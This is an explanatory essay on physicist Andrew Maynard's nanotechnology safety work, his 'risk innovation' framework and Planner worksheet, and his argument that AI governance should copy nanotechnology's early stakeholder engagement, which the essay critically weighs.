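# Andrew Maynard on what AI governance can learn from nanotechnology

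## Maynard's work on the safety of nanotechnology

Andrew Maynard is a physicist who spent about two decades studying the health risks of very small particles. He is now Professor of Advanced Technology Transitions at Arizona State University. He uses "advanced technology transition" to mean the period in which a powerful new technology changes how a society works. He argues that the people building and governing artificial intelligence should learn from nanotechnology, which he says avoided a public and regulatory failure because many kinds of people took part in its governance early. That history begins around 2000, when governments were racing to fund nanotechnology.

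### What nanotechnology promised, and what its backers feared

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of nanometers, or billionths of a meter. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometers thick. Familiar substances can have different properties at this scale. For example, *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that copper turns transparent and that gold, which is normally inert, becomes a chemical catalyst. An engineered nanomaterial is deliberately made with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometers in size, usually to exploit such a change.

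Governments hoped nanotechnology would create new industries. The United States set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001. Its stated aims were economic benefit, quality of life and national security, and by fiscal year 2006 thirteen federal agencies were spending about $1.3 billion a year on the research. The market research firm Lux Research forecast $2.6 trillion worth of products containing nanotechnology by 2014. The initiative had no money of its own and no authority over what the agencies studied. Much of what Maynard later told Congress related to this lack of funding and authority.

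Some of the early alarm about nanotechnology concerned self-replicating machines. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an article in *Wired*, the computer scientist Bill Joy popularized "gray goo", an imagined disaster in which such nanoscale machines consume all matter on Earth. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* brought a similar story to a larger audience. The alarm reached Congress, and the background paper for an April 2003 hearing, in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), records that many experts thought Joy's predictions belonged in science fiction. Among the more salient concerns, it lists the risk that Maynard worked on, that ordinary nanoparticles might enter living things easily and turn out to be toxic.

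Nanotechnology's backers also had the recent commercial failure of genetically modified food in mind. A National Academy of Sciences panel, which the House Committee on Science quoted at the same hearing, warned that technologists in nuclear power and genetically modified food had ignored social concerns and "suffered the consequences". Five years later David Rejeski, who directed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, made the same point to the Senate. He said that public concern had largely driven Europe's ban on modified foods, at a cost to American farmers, and that shoppers might one day look for a "No-Nano" label. By 2006 Lux Research was reporting that some large companies were avoiding nanotechnology for fear of liability or testing costs, and that others seemed to be dropping the word from their product descriptions. Industry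 therefore had a financial reason to want safety research.

### Why engineered nanomaterials strained risk assessment

Conventional risk assessment combines hazard, the capacity of a substance to do harm, with exposure, which is how much of it reaches a person or an ecosystem, by what route and for how long. A very hazardous substance sealed inside a device may pose almost no risk. Maynard applied this reasoning to nanomaterials in his 2007 congressional testimony, *Research on Environmental and Safety Impacts of Nanotechnology*. He said that exposure could be negligible for nano-engineered electronics but substantial for products that people eat, put on their skin or release into the environment.

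Regulators identified hazards mainly by chemical composition, although toxicologists already knew of exceptions. Long, thin asbestos fibers cause lung disease, but the same mineral ground into shorter pieces is much less harmful. Quartz dust damages the lungs less when a thin layer of clay coats the grains. This was a problem for regulating engineered nanomaterials, where such exceptions could become the norm because manufacturers choose size, shape and surface to change how the material behaves.

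Surface area is the easiest of these to quantify. Dividing a particle one micrometer across into particles ten nanometers across produces a million particles of the same chemical, with the same total mass but a hundred times the surface area. If the harm happens at the surface, a safety limit based on mass does not account for that increase. Hygienists are therefore unsure whether to measure mass, number of particles, or surface area in workplace air.

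In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), his testimony to Congress on the bill of that name, Maynard used an analogy to explain why a material's shape matters. A skillet and a knife are both mostly iron, but they do different jobs and injure people in different ways. These differences are obvious because the shapes are visible. But a jar of nanometer-sized titanium dioxide looks like any other white powder, and the structure that matters is visible only under an advanced microscope.

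Carbon nanotubes worried toxicologists most. A nanotube is a cylinder of carbon atoms a few nanometers or tens of nanometers wide and often thousands of times as long. It is made of the same element as the graphite in a pencil, but its shape resembles that of an asbestos fiber. Scientists had raised the possible health effects of putting nanotubes in commercial products as early as 1992.

In 2008 Craig Poland of the University of Edinburgh and nine co-authors, including Maynard, published a study in *Nature Nanotechnology* testing whether carbon nanotubes behave like asbestos. According to National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*, the researchers injected mice with four samples of nanotubes, two short and two long, and with short and long asbestos fibers for comparison. They injected low doses directly into the abdominal cavity, whose lining, the mesothelium, stood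 in for the similar lining of the chest, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. They then washed out the cavity with saline and examined the fluid. Only the mice given long fibers, whether asbestos or nanotubes, had immune cells and proteins in the fluid indicating strong inflammation. Those mice also showed signs of granulomas, scar-like clumps of immune cells on the lining.

This is evidence about hazard and has almost no bearing on exposure. Injection skips the steps of getting into the air, down into the lungs and across to the chest lining, and a fiber might fail at any of them. Inflammation and granulomas are also not cancer. Technology Law Source's *A Nano-Mesothelioma False Alarm* (2010) objected that injecting fibers into a mouse's abdomen does not mimic a person breathing them in. That objection is fair against anyone who read the study as proof that nanotubes give people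 mesothelioma, but Ken Donaldson, who led the research, had not read it that way. He called for more work on toxicity and on workplace exposure, and Chemistry World's *Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk* reported that nobody yet knew whether inhaling nanotubes at typical levels could harm workers. The paper's title calls it a pilot study. The study did establish that a regulator could not clear nanotubes on the ground that they were only carbon.

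### Maynard's route to Washington

Maynard came to nanotechnology safety through aerosol physics. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a 1992 Cambridge doctorate on collecting and analyzing ultrafine particles, followed by more than seven years at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. He first wrote about nanotechnology's health and safety problems in 1999, for that agency. From January 2000 to July 2005 he worked at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, where he later led the aerosols team. In 2004 and 2005 he also co-chaired the interagency working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health implications, through which federal agencies were supposed to coordinate their research on risk.

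In August 2005, a month after leaving government, Maynard became chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts had launched that year. He stayed until March 2010. The project published reports and kept public inventories, but did not make rules or fund laboratories. One inventory listed consumer products that claimed to use nanotechnology (nearly 300 in 2006, more than 600 by April 2008), and another listed research into the risks. Maynard could compare official statements with these inventories.

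In November 2006, Maynard and thirteen other scientists published a commentary in *Nature* that set five "grand challenges" for the field, each with a deadline.

| Challenge | Deadline, from November 2006 | Main components |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments to measure exposure in air and water | 3 to 10 years | A cheap personal air sampler (3 years); trackers for nanomaterials in water (5); sensors that also detect potential harm (10) |
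| Methods to evaluate toxicity | 5 to 15 years | Validated screening tests (5 years); systematic study of fiber-shaped nanomaterials (5); alternatives to animal testing (15) |
| Models to predict effects on health and the environment | 10 years | Models of behavior in the environment and in the body; materials that are safe by design |
| Systems to assess impact over a material's whole life | 5 years | Assessment from manufacture through use to disposal |
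| Strategic programs of risk research | 12 months | Collaboration between disciplines and with industry; communication with the public; international coordination |

The challenge with the shortest deadline required no scientific advance. Governments could set up research programs within a year if they chose to, and the other four challenges depended on those programs. The mouse study was an early response to the call for work on fibers, coming less than two years after the commentary.

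### What he told Congress was missing

Maynard testified to the House science committee three times between September 2006 and April 2008, and his main complaint hardly changed. At the first hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Science's *Research on Environmental and Safety Impacts of Nanotechnology* (2006), he argued that federal agencies were doing good studies of their own choosing, but nobody was deciding which studies the country needed. He compared this to a rich man who hires twenty of the best builders in America but no architect, and gets a house that is a mess despite its perfect countertops. Maynard's old working group had released a report on research needs that morning, which he called useful, but he added that "a list is not a research strategy".

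Maynard pointed out that the project's inventory listed 24 studies on the effects of nanomaterials in the lungs and none specifically on the gut, although companies were already making nanomaterials for people to eat. He wondered whether anyone had weighed the relative risks, or whether lung toxicologists were simply more active in the field.

Maynard also disputed the government's figures for spending on research into the environmental, health and safety (EHS) effects of nanotechnology. The government put its annual EHS spending at $38.5 million, but Maynard's project reviewed each study and counted $11 million that was highly relevant to risk. The National Nanotechnology Initiative later published a list of 246 projects for 2006, worth $68 million. In April 2008 Maynard told the committee that, by his project's count, only 62 of them were highly relevant, and those came to about $13 million.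 His project's own fuller inventory, which included studies the government had left out, raised the highly relevant total to about $20 million.

Whether the government or Maynard was right depends largely on which studies count as risk research. GAO independently checked a different official total, the $37.7 million that the initiative had reported for fiscal year 2006. It found that 22 of 119 projects, worth about $7 million, were not mainly about risk; many explored how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect hazards. That leaves roughly $30 million, well above Maynard's figure, but he counted only "highly relevant" work. Including the studies his team rated "substantially relevant" brings its total for 2006 to $37.8 million, almost the same as the official number, though the two lists of studies differed. The government was overstating its spending, but Maynard's headline comparison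 made the overstatement look larger than it would under a looser but defensible definition.

His argument about strategy holds up better because it does not depend on a definition. GAO agreed that the agencies had not yet finished a long-term research plan. It disagreed with him about coordination, which it judged generally effective, partly because agency officials were satisfied with it. Maynard had attended the same meetings, but he had testified in 2007 that even a group with some of the best minds in government makes little progress when its members have no time for the job.

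By then he wanted a tenth of the federal nanotechnology research budget to go to environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, including at least $50 million a year for urgent, specific questions. He wanted one named official to have the authority to move money between agencies, and he wanted government and industry to pay jointly for research that neither could do credibly alone. He also asked for about $1 million a year for two-way communication with the public. Reported EHS spending rose to $90 million in 2010, according to a later GAO audit, but that was about 5 percent of the total, half the share he had asked for, and the auditors still doubted that all of the spending was classified correctly.

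Maynard's testimony included praise as well as criticism. In 2006 he credited government and industry with looking into the risks at an unusually early stage, "perhaps uniquely" for an emerging technology. But he faulted the follow-through, including efforts to involve the public. Polling for the project in 2007 found that seven in ten American adults had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, which he called a significant failing of the national initiative. His criticism at the time complicates the current use of nanotechnology as a model of early engagement.

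### A test case, and second thoughts about novelty

Maynard began to draw wider lessons from nanotechnology in 2009, when he called it "a test case for other emerging technologies" in *Ensuring success through safety*, a short article for policymakers in Public Service Review. There were no documented cases of harm from engineered nanomaterials at the time. He thought nanotechnology might have little in common with genetically modified crops, but concluded from the crops that public opinion can decide whether a technology succeeds. He therefore thought nanotechnology needed both safe products and public trust in the governments and companies in charge of them.

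In 2007, the first thing Maynard asked of Congress was to acknowledge that nanomaterials might behave in unconventional ways. He revised this part of his case in *Is novelty in nanomaterials overrated when it comes to risk?* (2014). He accepted that the emphasis had made sense when the materials first reached the market and little was known about them, but argued that novelty was an unreliable long-term guide to danger.

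One reason is that people disagree about what counts as novel. Some nanomaterials have physical properties that exist only at the nanoscale. Others are useful merely because they are small, like the particles that carry a drug through the leaky blood vessels around a tumor. A toxicologist who studies only the first kind may overlook harm from the second. Novel properties can also fade in use. Manufacturers combine materials, and what later rubs off a product may behave quite differently from the pure substance tested in a laboratory, so a striking result with the pure substance can exaggerate the danger to a customer. Researchers also had not found any threshold at 100 nanometers below which substances suddenly become more harmful. Particles tens of micrometers across can also get into the lungs and gut and cause injury.

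Maynard proposed starting instead from plausible products that companies are likely to make, following each one from factory to disposal, and asking where people or ecosystems would come into contact with what it sheds. This makes exposure a priority in the assessment again, after a decade in which unusual hazards had drawn most of the attention. He conceded one drawback, that the nanoscale would no longer be the main reason for concern, but suggested that this might be a good thing.

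## Risk innovation: treating risk as a threat to value

Maynard's work on nanomaterials mostly concerned physical harm, which toxicologists know how to measure, at least in principle. Genetically modified food had shown that a technology can also run into trouble for other reasons. Customers may distrust the company behind it or think the benefits go to the wrong people, or someone may use it in ways its makers never intended. Conventional risk assessment does little to help a company with these problems. In "Why we need risk innovation," published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2015, Maynard proposed an approach that would cover them as well as physical harm.

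He gave a seminar under the same title that November for the Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes (CSPO), a policy center at Arizona State. According to the abstract, CSPO's *Why we need Risk Innovation* (2015), people were still struggling to say what nanotechnology meant fifteen years after it had topped the list of emerging risks, and gene editing, driverless cars and artificial intelligence had since joined the list. The larger concern in the abstract was combinations of technologies, such as someone designing an organism with AI and ordering the gene editing from a cloud service. A few weeks later, in *Thinking innovatively about the risks of tech innovation*, Maynard (2016) complained that regulators were applying rules written for older products, such as medical devices that could not communicate, to new ones.

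### Value

Innovation usually means creating value that someone will pay for. Maynard borrowed this idea and defined risk as a threat to value. That value may exist now or in the future, and people, organizations and societies each define it differently. It includes health, profit and possessions, as well as professional standing, cultural identity and deeply held beliefs. In the 2016 article, Maynard identified the equivalent of a market as everyone who has something under threat and is willing to invest in protecting it. A developer who ignores those people may end up threatening "what people are prepared to fight for".

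Treating risk as a threat to value gives a business a selfish reason to care about other people's losses. *The Ethical and Responsible Development and Application of Advanced Brain Machine Interfaces* (2019), which Maynard wrote with his Arizona State colleague Marissa Scragg, gives two examples. A product that seems to invade people's privacy can provoke a backlash, which damages trust and then sales. A company that develops military applications without consulting its workforce may lose skilled employees.

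Like Maynard, the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), which advises on risk policy, defines risk in terms of what people value. Its *What do we mean by 'Risk Governance'?* describes risk as uncertainty about the consequences of something "with respect to something that humans value". Maynard's more distinctive contribution was to present the idea in terms an entrepreneur would recognize and to build tools around it.

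### The eighteen orphan risks

Maynard uses the term "orphan risks" for risks that are hard to quantify, easy to ignore, and have no agreed tools or standards for managing them. Companies often know about these risks. Maynard said in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week, Andrew Maynard, Tech Transitions Expert* that companies neglect them because it is hard to connect spending on, say, trust or ethical behavior with short-term profits.

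His team drew up a list of eighteen by looking at the problems entrepreneurs face. The definitions here condense those of Maynard and Scragg.

| Social and ethical factors | Organizations and systems | Unintended consequences of emerging technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics: a business crosses the often unclear line into unethical behavior | Bad actors: enterprises behave questionably or cause unacceptable harm | Black swan events: something very unlikely happens and has a large effect |
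| Perception: people think the technology threatens something important to them | Geopolitics: a business has no plan for shifts in international politics | Co-opted tech: people use a product in ways that undermine its maker's intention |
| Privacy: the use or misuse of personal data causes social trouble | Governance and regulation: the laws and policies that govern a business change | Health and environment: a technology behaves in novel ways that could harm people or nature |
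| Social justice and equity: a product or practice disadvantages part of society | Organizational values and culture: business practice clashes with what founders and members care about | Intergenerational impacts: effects pass from one generation to another |
| Social trends: norms or consumer expectations shift | Reputation and trust: a business barely understands how its conduct affects trust | Loss of agency: a product leaves people or organizations less able to act for themselves |
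| Worldview: a technology meets deep beliefs about how the world should work | Standards: a business does not engage with evolving requirements, guidelines and norms | Product lifecycle: sourcing, manufacture, use or disposal has unintended effects |

The list deliberately leaves out risks that companies already have established methods for, such as cyber security. Health and environment is a partial exception. Regulators have assessed such harm for decades, but the entry covers only technologies novel enough to cause new kinds of harm. Maynard had described nanomaterials to Congress in similar terms in 2007.

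### The Planner, step by step

Maynard traces the tools to his time working with student entrepreneurs at the University of Michigan. At Arizona State he launched a Risk Innovation Accelerator in 2017 and renamed it the Risk Innovation Nexus in 2019, as he recounts in Arizona State University's *Why Risk Innovation is critical to the futures we aspire to*. Its central tool was the Risk Innovation Planner, a two-page worksheet for people who can spare an hour or two. Maynard (2023), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a seminar that December, reproduced the whole worksheet. It takes a team through four stages:

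1. The team names three areas of value for each of four groups: the enterprise itself, its investors, its customers and its community. From these twelve it circles the two or three most valuable areas to work on over the next few months.
2. It circles the orphan risks that could threaten those priorities, with the help of cards that define each risk and describe scenarios. It then writes down the specific way in which each chosen risk could do damage.
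3. It picks a few actions for the coming quarter and notes what each one is, why it is worth doing and how to do it. Each action should take no more than two to four weeks. The suggestions include talking to a customer, reading a book and drafting a policy.
4. At the end of the quarter it reviews which actions were worth the time, and starts again.

The Nexus also made question cards for teams that did not know where to begin. The question on one card, quoted in Arizona State University's *Orphan risks*, is how changing rules and norms on personal data could affect the business. A team that finds the question relevant then looks up six orphan risks, including privacy and less obvious ones such as social trends and loss of agency.

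### A hypothetical AI company

In the same slides, Maynard applied the method to an imaginary AI company governed by a nonprofit. He gave each group three areas of value.

| Group | Areas of value |
|---|---|
| Enterprise | Innovation and research excellence; safety and ethical standards; sustainability and growth |
| Investors | Financial returns; impact and legacy; risk mitigation |
| Customers | Access to advanced tools; reliability and trust; empowerment and capability expansion |
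| Communities | Equitable access and inclusion; societal advancement; responsible innovation |

He then selected eight orphan risks: ethics, perception, social justice and equity, loss of agency, black swan events, governance and regulation, organizational values and culture, and reputation and trust. The slides include no written reasons for the selection. Two of the links between risks and values are easy to infer, but these inferences are not Maynard's own account.

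Organizational values and culture could threaten the company's safety standards and its investors' returns. The nonprofit's directors are meant to protect the mission, while the investors want their money back. If the directors act on a safety concern in a way that ruins the investors, staff and investors may force them out, and the company may then lose its safety standards too.

Something similar had happened at OpenAI a month before the seminar. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, OpenAI's nonprofit directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. This nearly wiped out the for-profit subsidiary and its investors. After 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board reinstated Altman, and the directors came under pressure to step down.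 Maynard labeled his company hypothetical and did not say he had modeled it on OpenAI, though an earlier slide joked about OpenAI's corporate politics. The Planner might have prompted a board like OpenAI's to consider beforehand how the staff would react, but it would not have helped the board decide whether firing the chief executive was right.

Loss of agency could threaten the "empowerment" that customers are paying for. Someone who hands most of their writing and analysis to an AI system may get more done at first but gradually lose the ability to do the work alone or to check the system's output. Such customers depend on the company and may turn against it if the price rises or the product gets worse.

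Maynard did not select co-opted tech or bad actors, though he names disinformation as a threat from AI on later slides in the same talk. Another user might easily have chosen both.

### Opportunities, and the cost of going slowly

The seminar slides also contain a four-cell grid that separates threats from opportunities and the near term from the long term. Maynard filled it in for three areas and added mechanisms that might help in each.

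| Area | Threats | Opportunities | Some of the mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Unfair advantages; diminished critical thinking | Personalized learning at scale; rethinking learning | Checks and balances; a change of mindset |
| Research | Missed opportunities; unintended consequences | Accelerated discovery; transformative leaps | New tools; governance; engagement with many stakeholders |
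| A healthy society | Misinformation and disinformation; social collapse | Social cohesion; "futures we aspire to" | AI literacy; countering influence operations |

The grid makes a policymaker consider all four cells before acting on any of them. For example, a school that bans AI to prevent unfair advantages also gives up personalized learning.

Maynard counts missed opportunities as threats because his definition of risk includes future value. He accepts that naive or irresponsible development of AI can threaten what people value now, but adds that slow or "throttled" development could threaten value they hope to create. He had held this view since at least 2016, when he wrote a World Economic Forum article, *Let's ask a different question*, whose full title continues "How risky is it not to develop emerging technologies?" He also assumes that nobody can prevent transformative AI. "All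 we can do is steer it," he told the seminar, according to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024).

Delay can do harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. But existing value and future value are hard to compare. People can say what they stand to lose today, whereas estimates of future value are forecasts, and many come from the companies selling the technology. A company could describe almost any safety rule as a threat to future value, and the framework includes no test of whether the claim is true. The grid also has no way to show that some harms are permanent, while delay usually only postpones a benefit.

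### Ranking risks and settling conflicts

In 2018 Maynard spoke at a conference run by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research center at the University of Cambridge. The centre's summary of the talk describes risk innovation as "more a mindset than a methodology". This answers part of the complaint that the approach is imprecise, since nobody expects a mindset to produce numbers. But a year later Maynard and Scragg were calling it a methodology, and the Nexus was offering it as a toolkit, so it is fair to ask what the tools can do.

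Maynard and Scragg used the risk innovation approach to map the risks around the brain implants that Elon Musk's company Neuralink was developing. They looked for clusters on the map and found the most orphan risks under organizations and systems. A cluster shows how often the two of them judged a risk relevant, so the map cannot rank risks by probability or severity. They call the exercise "necessarily subjective", and they guessed at the developers' values.

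Later the two led three 90-minute workshops on technologies for preserving biological material, covering food, human health and biodiversity. Seventeen people from sixteen organizations took part. Five risks came up often in all three workshops: ethics, perception, black swan events, governance and regulation, and reputation and trust. All five are also on the brain implant map and among the eight that Maynard chose for his AI company. Perhaps every new technology faces these problems, or perhaps the categories are broad enough to fit anything. Either way, a company learns little from the label alone. The more useful part of the Planner is probably where companies are asked to write down exactly how a risk could do damage.

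Conflicts between groups are harder still. Equitable access for communities may reduce financial returns for investors, and the Planner has no rule for choosing between them. A team chooses at most three priorities each quarter, so it must leave out at least one of the four groups, and nothing stops it from leaving out the community every time. The team can also complete the worksheet without asking anyone outside the company. Even in the workshops, representatives of companies, nonprofits, agencies and museums wrote down what they thought communities valued. Maynard and Scragg concede that their approach "can thus be seen to favor the enterprise", but argue that it widens the enterprise's view of who might be hurt.

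The framework also cannot constrain a company that ignores it, because using it is voluntary. Maynard relies on the people under threat to push back, and in the interview with The Innovator he pointed to resistance to Monsanto's modified crops. Pushback works when the people harmed can boycott a product, resign or win over a regulator, but it works badly when they are few or poor, or never find out what harmed them. Maynard and Scragg warn that disregarding stakeholders can quickly shut a company down, but the companies whose troubles they cite, Facebook, Google and Amazon, all stayed in business. They acknowledge that quantitative evidence on how such risks affect innovation "remains elusive".

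### Existential risk

Maynard's 2018 talk in Cambridge applied risk innovation to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he argued that the risks and benefits of AI, gene editing and autonomous vehicles often fall outside conventional frameworks. He thought this was especially clear where new capabilities make existential risks more likely, or where new knowledge makes people more aware of them. Governments, businesses, nonprofits and consumers would therefore need to radically change how they think about risk and act on it.

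Maynard's definition of risk suits human extinction, because extinction would destroy everything people value, including all the future value they might have created, and there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. The Planner, which came a year after the talk, suits it much less well. It depends on a company's fear of how customers, employees and regulators will react, and extinction would leave nobody to react. The closest item on its list is black swan events, but Maynard and Scragg restrict these to very low probabilities, which excludes a catastrophe that someone considers likely. The Planner's actions also take place within one company over a few weeks, while preventing a catastrophe from AI might require several rival companies to hold back at the same time.

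### Use and evaluation

Before the workshops, the method's main users were individual companies, mostly startups. No study seems to have compared companies that used the Planner with similar companies that did not, so there is no good evidence that it prevents failures or harm. The workshop organizers, who included the method's creators, judged it highly effective at producing insights. They also said that participants needed more than 90 minutes, that the study was not designed to prove a positive impact, and that follow-up research was needed.

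The Nexus appears to have closed as a staffed program. In 2020 Maynard wrote for Arizona State University that its seed funding was running out and that the tools would remain free. The university's *Risk Innovation Nexus* page now describes its courses, workshops and consulting in the past tense. Its *Risk Innovation Lab* page, still online in July 2026, says the lab is "actively working" with entrepreneurs through the Nexus, but that page is probably out of date, since the past-tense account fits the end of the funding. The worksheets outlasted the program, and Maynard was still directing people to them in his December 2023 slides.

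## Did broad consultation make nanotechnology succeed, and should AI copy it?

Maynard's December 2023 slides list five aids to managing the arrival of AI. The first is learning from earlier technologies, and the third is risk innovation. Maynard and Sean Dudley, a colleague at Arizona State, had made the case for the first earlier that year in a *Nature Nanotechnology* commentary, "Navigating Advanced Technology Transitions Using Lessons from Nanotechnology". They also wrote a companion article for general readers in The Conversation.

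### The argument

In the companion article, Maynard and Dudley reason roughly as follows:

1. Nanotechnology faced a possible backlash. The public had recently turned against genetically modified crops. Campaign groups such as the ETC Group and Friends of the Earth disputed claims that nanotechnology was safe, and environmental extremists even ran a bombing campaign against researchers.
2. Government and industry brought in critics and outside scholars early, including many who were not authorities on nanotechnology.
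3. Together they produced partnerships, agreed technical standards and programs at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries.
4. Nanotechnology then spread, and it now underlies many everyday products and some of the hardware that runs AI.
5. AI is leaving such people out. In 2023 the White House was giving priority to meetings with the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings favored technical experts.

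Maynard and Dudley say that people who don't know how AI works can often still understand its implications, and that they know things developers don't. They also think the early years of a technology set its course for decades, so people consulted late can change less.

### The institutions they credit

Maynard and Dudley give most of the credit in the United States to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which helped bring researchers, companies, educators and activists together. In 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which called for "regular and ongoing public discussions". It suggested citizens' panels and consensus conferences, a Danish format in which ordinary people question experts and write recommendations together.

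The act's supporters could point to Arizona State's Center for Nanotechnology in Society, which received a little over $1 million a year in federal money to study the technology's social side. In 2008 the center ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum on using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, with a version of the Danish format spread over six locations. Outside government, the Environmental Defense Fund and the chemical company DuPont jointly wrote a framework for managing the risks of nanomaterials.

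Maynard had roles in several of these institutions. According to his curriculum vitae, he represented the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies on the OECD's nanomaterials working party from 2005 to 2007 and sat on the Arizona State center's board of visitors from 2012 to 2015. So he saw the work up close, but he is also partly judging his own record.

The center's director, David Guston, was much less impressed by the national effort. In *Public Engagement with Nanotechnology*, a guest post on Maynard's blog, Guston (2010) wrote that the government had not engaged the public as robustly as it might have. The initiative held its first large workshop on the subject in May 2006, three years after the act, and seems never to have published a report on it. The president's science advisers treated engagement mainly as a way to keep public support for nanotechnology. Guston added in the comments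 that the forums that grantees did run had no coordinated way to inform policy.

Guston's center stood to gain from more spending on engagement, but he was criticizing the program that funded him. Georgia Miller of Friends of the Earth Australia replied that he had understated the problem. She cited a European-backed survey of 70 engagement exercises worldwide, whose researchers thought many amounted to "manipulation", "therapy" or "informing".

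The second step of the argument is therefore only partly true. Organized groups and scholars from other fields took part early, but the general public mostly didn't, as Maynard complained to Congress at the time.

### Responsible innovation and responsible AI

Maynard wants AI to meet the standard of responsible innovation, which Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out in *Research Policy* in 2013. It has four parts. The definitions here follow Arizona State University's *Responsible Innovation and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing that OpenAI's Deep Research tool wrote and Maynard reviewed and edited. The examples are about a hypothetical company building an AI system to rank job applicants.

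- Anticipation means thinking ahead about a technology's effects, including unintended ones. The company might ask what happens if most large employers buy its system, since an applicant it wrongly marks down would then lose out everywhere.
- Reflexivity means that developers question their own assumptions and purposes. This company may be assuming that the people employers hired in the past were the best candidates.
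- Inclusion means involving a broad range of people, from experts to those the technology affects. Here they would include job seekers, recruiters, unions and disability groups.
- Responsiveness means being able to change course. If deaf applicants show that the system misjudges their video interviews, the company redesigns that feature or drops it.

Responsible AI is the more familiar term in the industry. It covers the principles and practices that developers and policymakers use to make AI systems safe, fair and accountable. The briefing's examples include Google's model cards, which document a model's performance and limits, and an IBM toolkit that tests models for bias.

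Maynard told his 2023 audience that there was "a knowledge and practice gap" between responsible innovation and responsible AI. According to ASU News, he also said that computer scientists had played an outsized role in AI without adequately understanding the social consequences. He didn't explain the gap on his slide, but the hiring system may illustrate it. The company could pass an audit for equal treatment of men and women without asking whether one product should influence so many careers, and without talking to any job seekers.

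Researchers in the two fields had been in contact for years. In a call recorded in *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead 2014), Nick Beckstead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State, how responsible innovation related to catastrophic risks from AI. Brundage later led policy research at OpenAI. Yet *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) reported that the responsible innovation literature had so far played a limited role in AI practice.

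That paper also identified a practical difficulty, which is that users adapt general-purpose models to tasks the developer neither chose nor controls. A company selling a hiring tool knows roughly whom to consult, but a company releasing a general language model doesn't. In 2026, Stilgoe was still working on how his framework fits AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Implications and inferences* (2026) lists a lecture he was due to give that year on "rethinking responsible innovation in AI".

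### Why no backlash came

Maynard and Dudley treat nanotechnology's spread as evidence that the consultation worked. Nanotechnology has certainly spread. Roco (2023), in *NNI at 20 years*, puts worldwide revenue from products that need nanotechnology to be competitive at about $3 trillion by 2020. But Mihail Roco helped found the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and the total depends heavily on what counts as nanotechnology. Chipmakers would also have kept shrinking their circuits whether or not anyone had consulted the public.

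It is harder to explain why so few people objected. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham, observed in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* (2018) that the outcry academics had expected never came, "despite of (or because of)" all the engagement. She did not say which, but she noted that public awareness of nanotechnology never rose very far, and people are unlikely to protest against a technology they have barely heard of.

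An episode from 2010 supports the idea that people weren't paying attention. That March, AOL News ran an investigative series claiming that nanoparticles could cause disease and death and that the government was doing little about it. The series alarmed nanotechnology's promoters, and the national initiative's coordinating office quickly issued a rebuttal. But the series got little public notice, according to Bosso's *Settling into the midstream?* (2016). If consultation had built public trust, one might expect people to have heard the accusations and rejected them, but most seem never to have heard them.

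Christopher Bosso, a political scientist at Northeastern University, reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology from 2003 to 2013. He found that nanomaterials were reaching the American market under environmental laws written mostly between 1969 and 1976. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to fill the gaps with a voluntary scheme, but companies gave it little useful information about the nanomaterials they were handling. Congress updated the main chemicals law in 2016, partly because of concern about new nanomaterials, but Bosso thought more fundamental reform would probably need a crisis. On his account, the lack of a crisis helps explain why the old system survived, and is weak evidence that anyone had built a better one.

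He also expected nanotechnology to disappear as a subject of debate. An antimicrobial coating is a pesticide under American law, and a particle that carries medicine to the brain is a drug. Regulators and campaigners who already deal with pesticides or drugs will deal with these products too, so nobody needs a movement against nanotechnology itself. Bosso does give engagement some credit. He says federal funding for social research created a network of experts who were independent of industry and government, which he calls "no trivial legacy".

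Perhaps the public was never very hostile to nanotechnology. Hilary Sutcliffe, a British specialist in technology governance, made this case in the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017). Public dialogues had found people generally supportive, provided the technology did more good than harm. A consultation for the German government found that most of the aversion was among experts and academics. Companies took the word "nano" off their packaging anyway, a habit Sutcliffe calls "nanophobia phobia". If she is right, engagement did little to prevent a public backlash, although it did show that one was unlikely.

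Maynard and Dudley's article comes closest to an answer in its account of protests and bombings. These show that some people were hostile, but a bombing campaign by extremists is weak evidence of what most people thought.

Sutcliffe also quoted a Greenpeace campaigner who wished his side had worried less about the "ology" and more about identifying the real dangers. "We probably lost ten years because of this," the campaigner said. Consultation on nanotechnology as a whole had drawn attention away from particular materials. Scholars had seen the problem by 2009, when *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* described nanotechnology as a collection of disparate technologies and questioned whether it was a useful category for regulators.

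Maynard had largely accepted this criticism before Sutcliffe published it. In 2014 he proposed assessing plausible products rather than nanoscale novelty, and he then co-chaired the World Economic Forum council whose members she consulted. But the 2023 article again treats nanotechnology as one thing that society handled well. AI is at least as broad a label, and a single consultation covering hiring software, chatbots and weapons could waste time in the same way.

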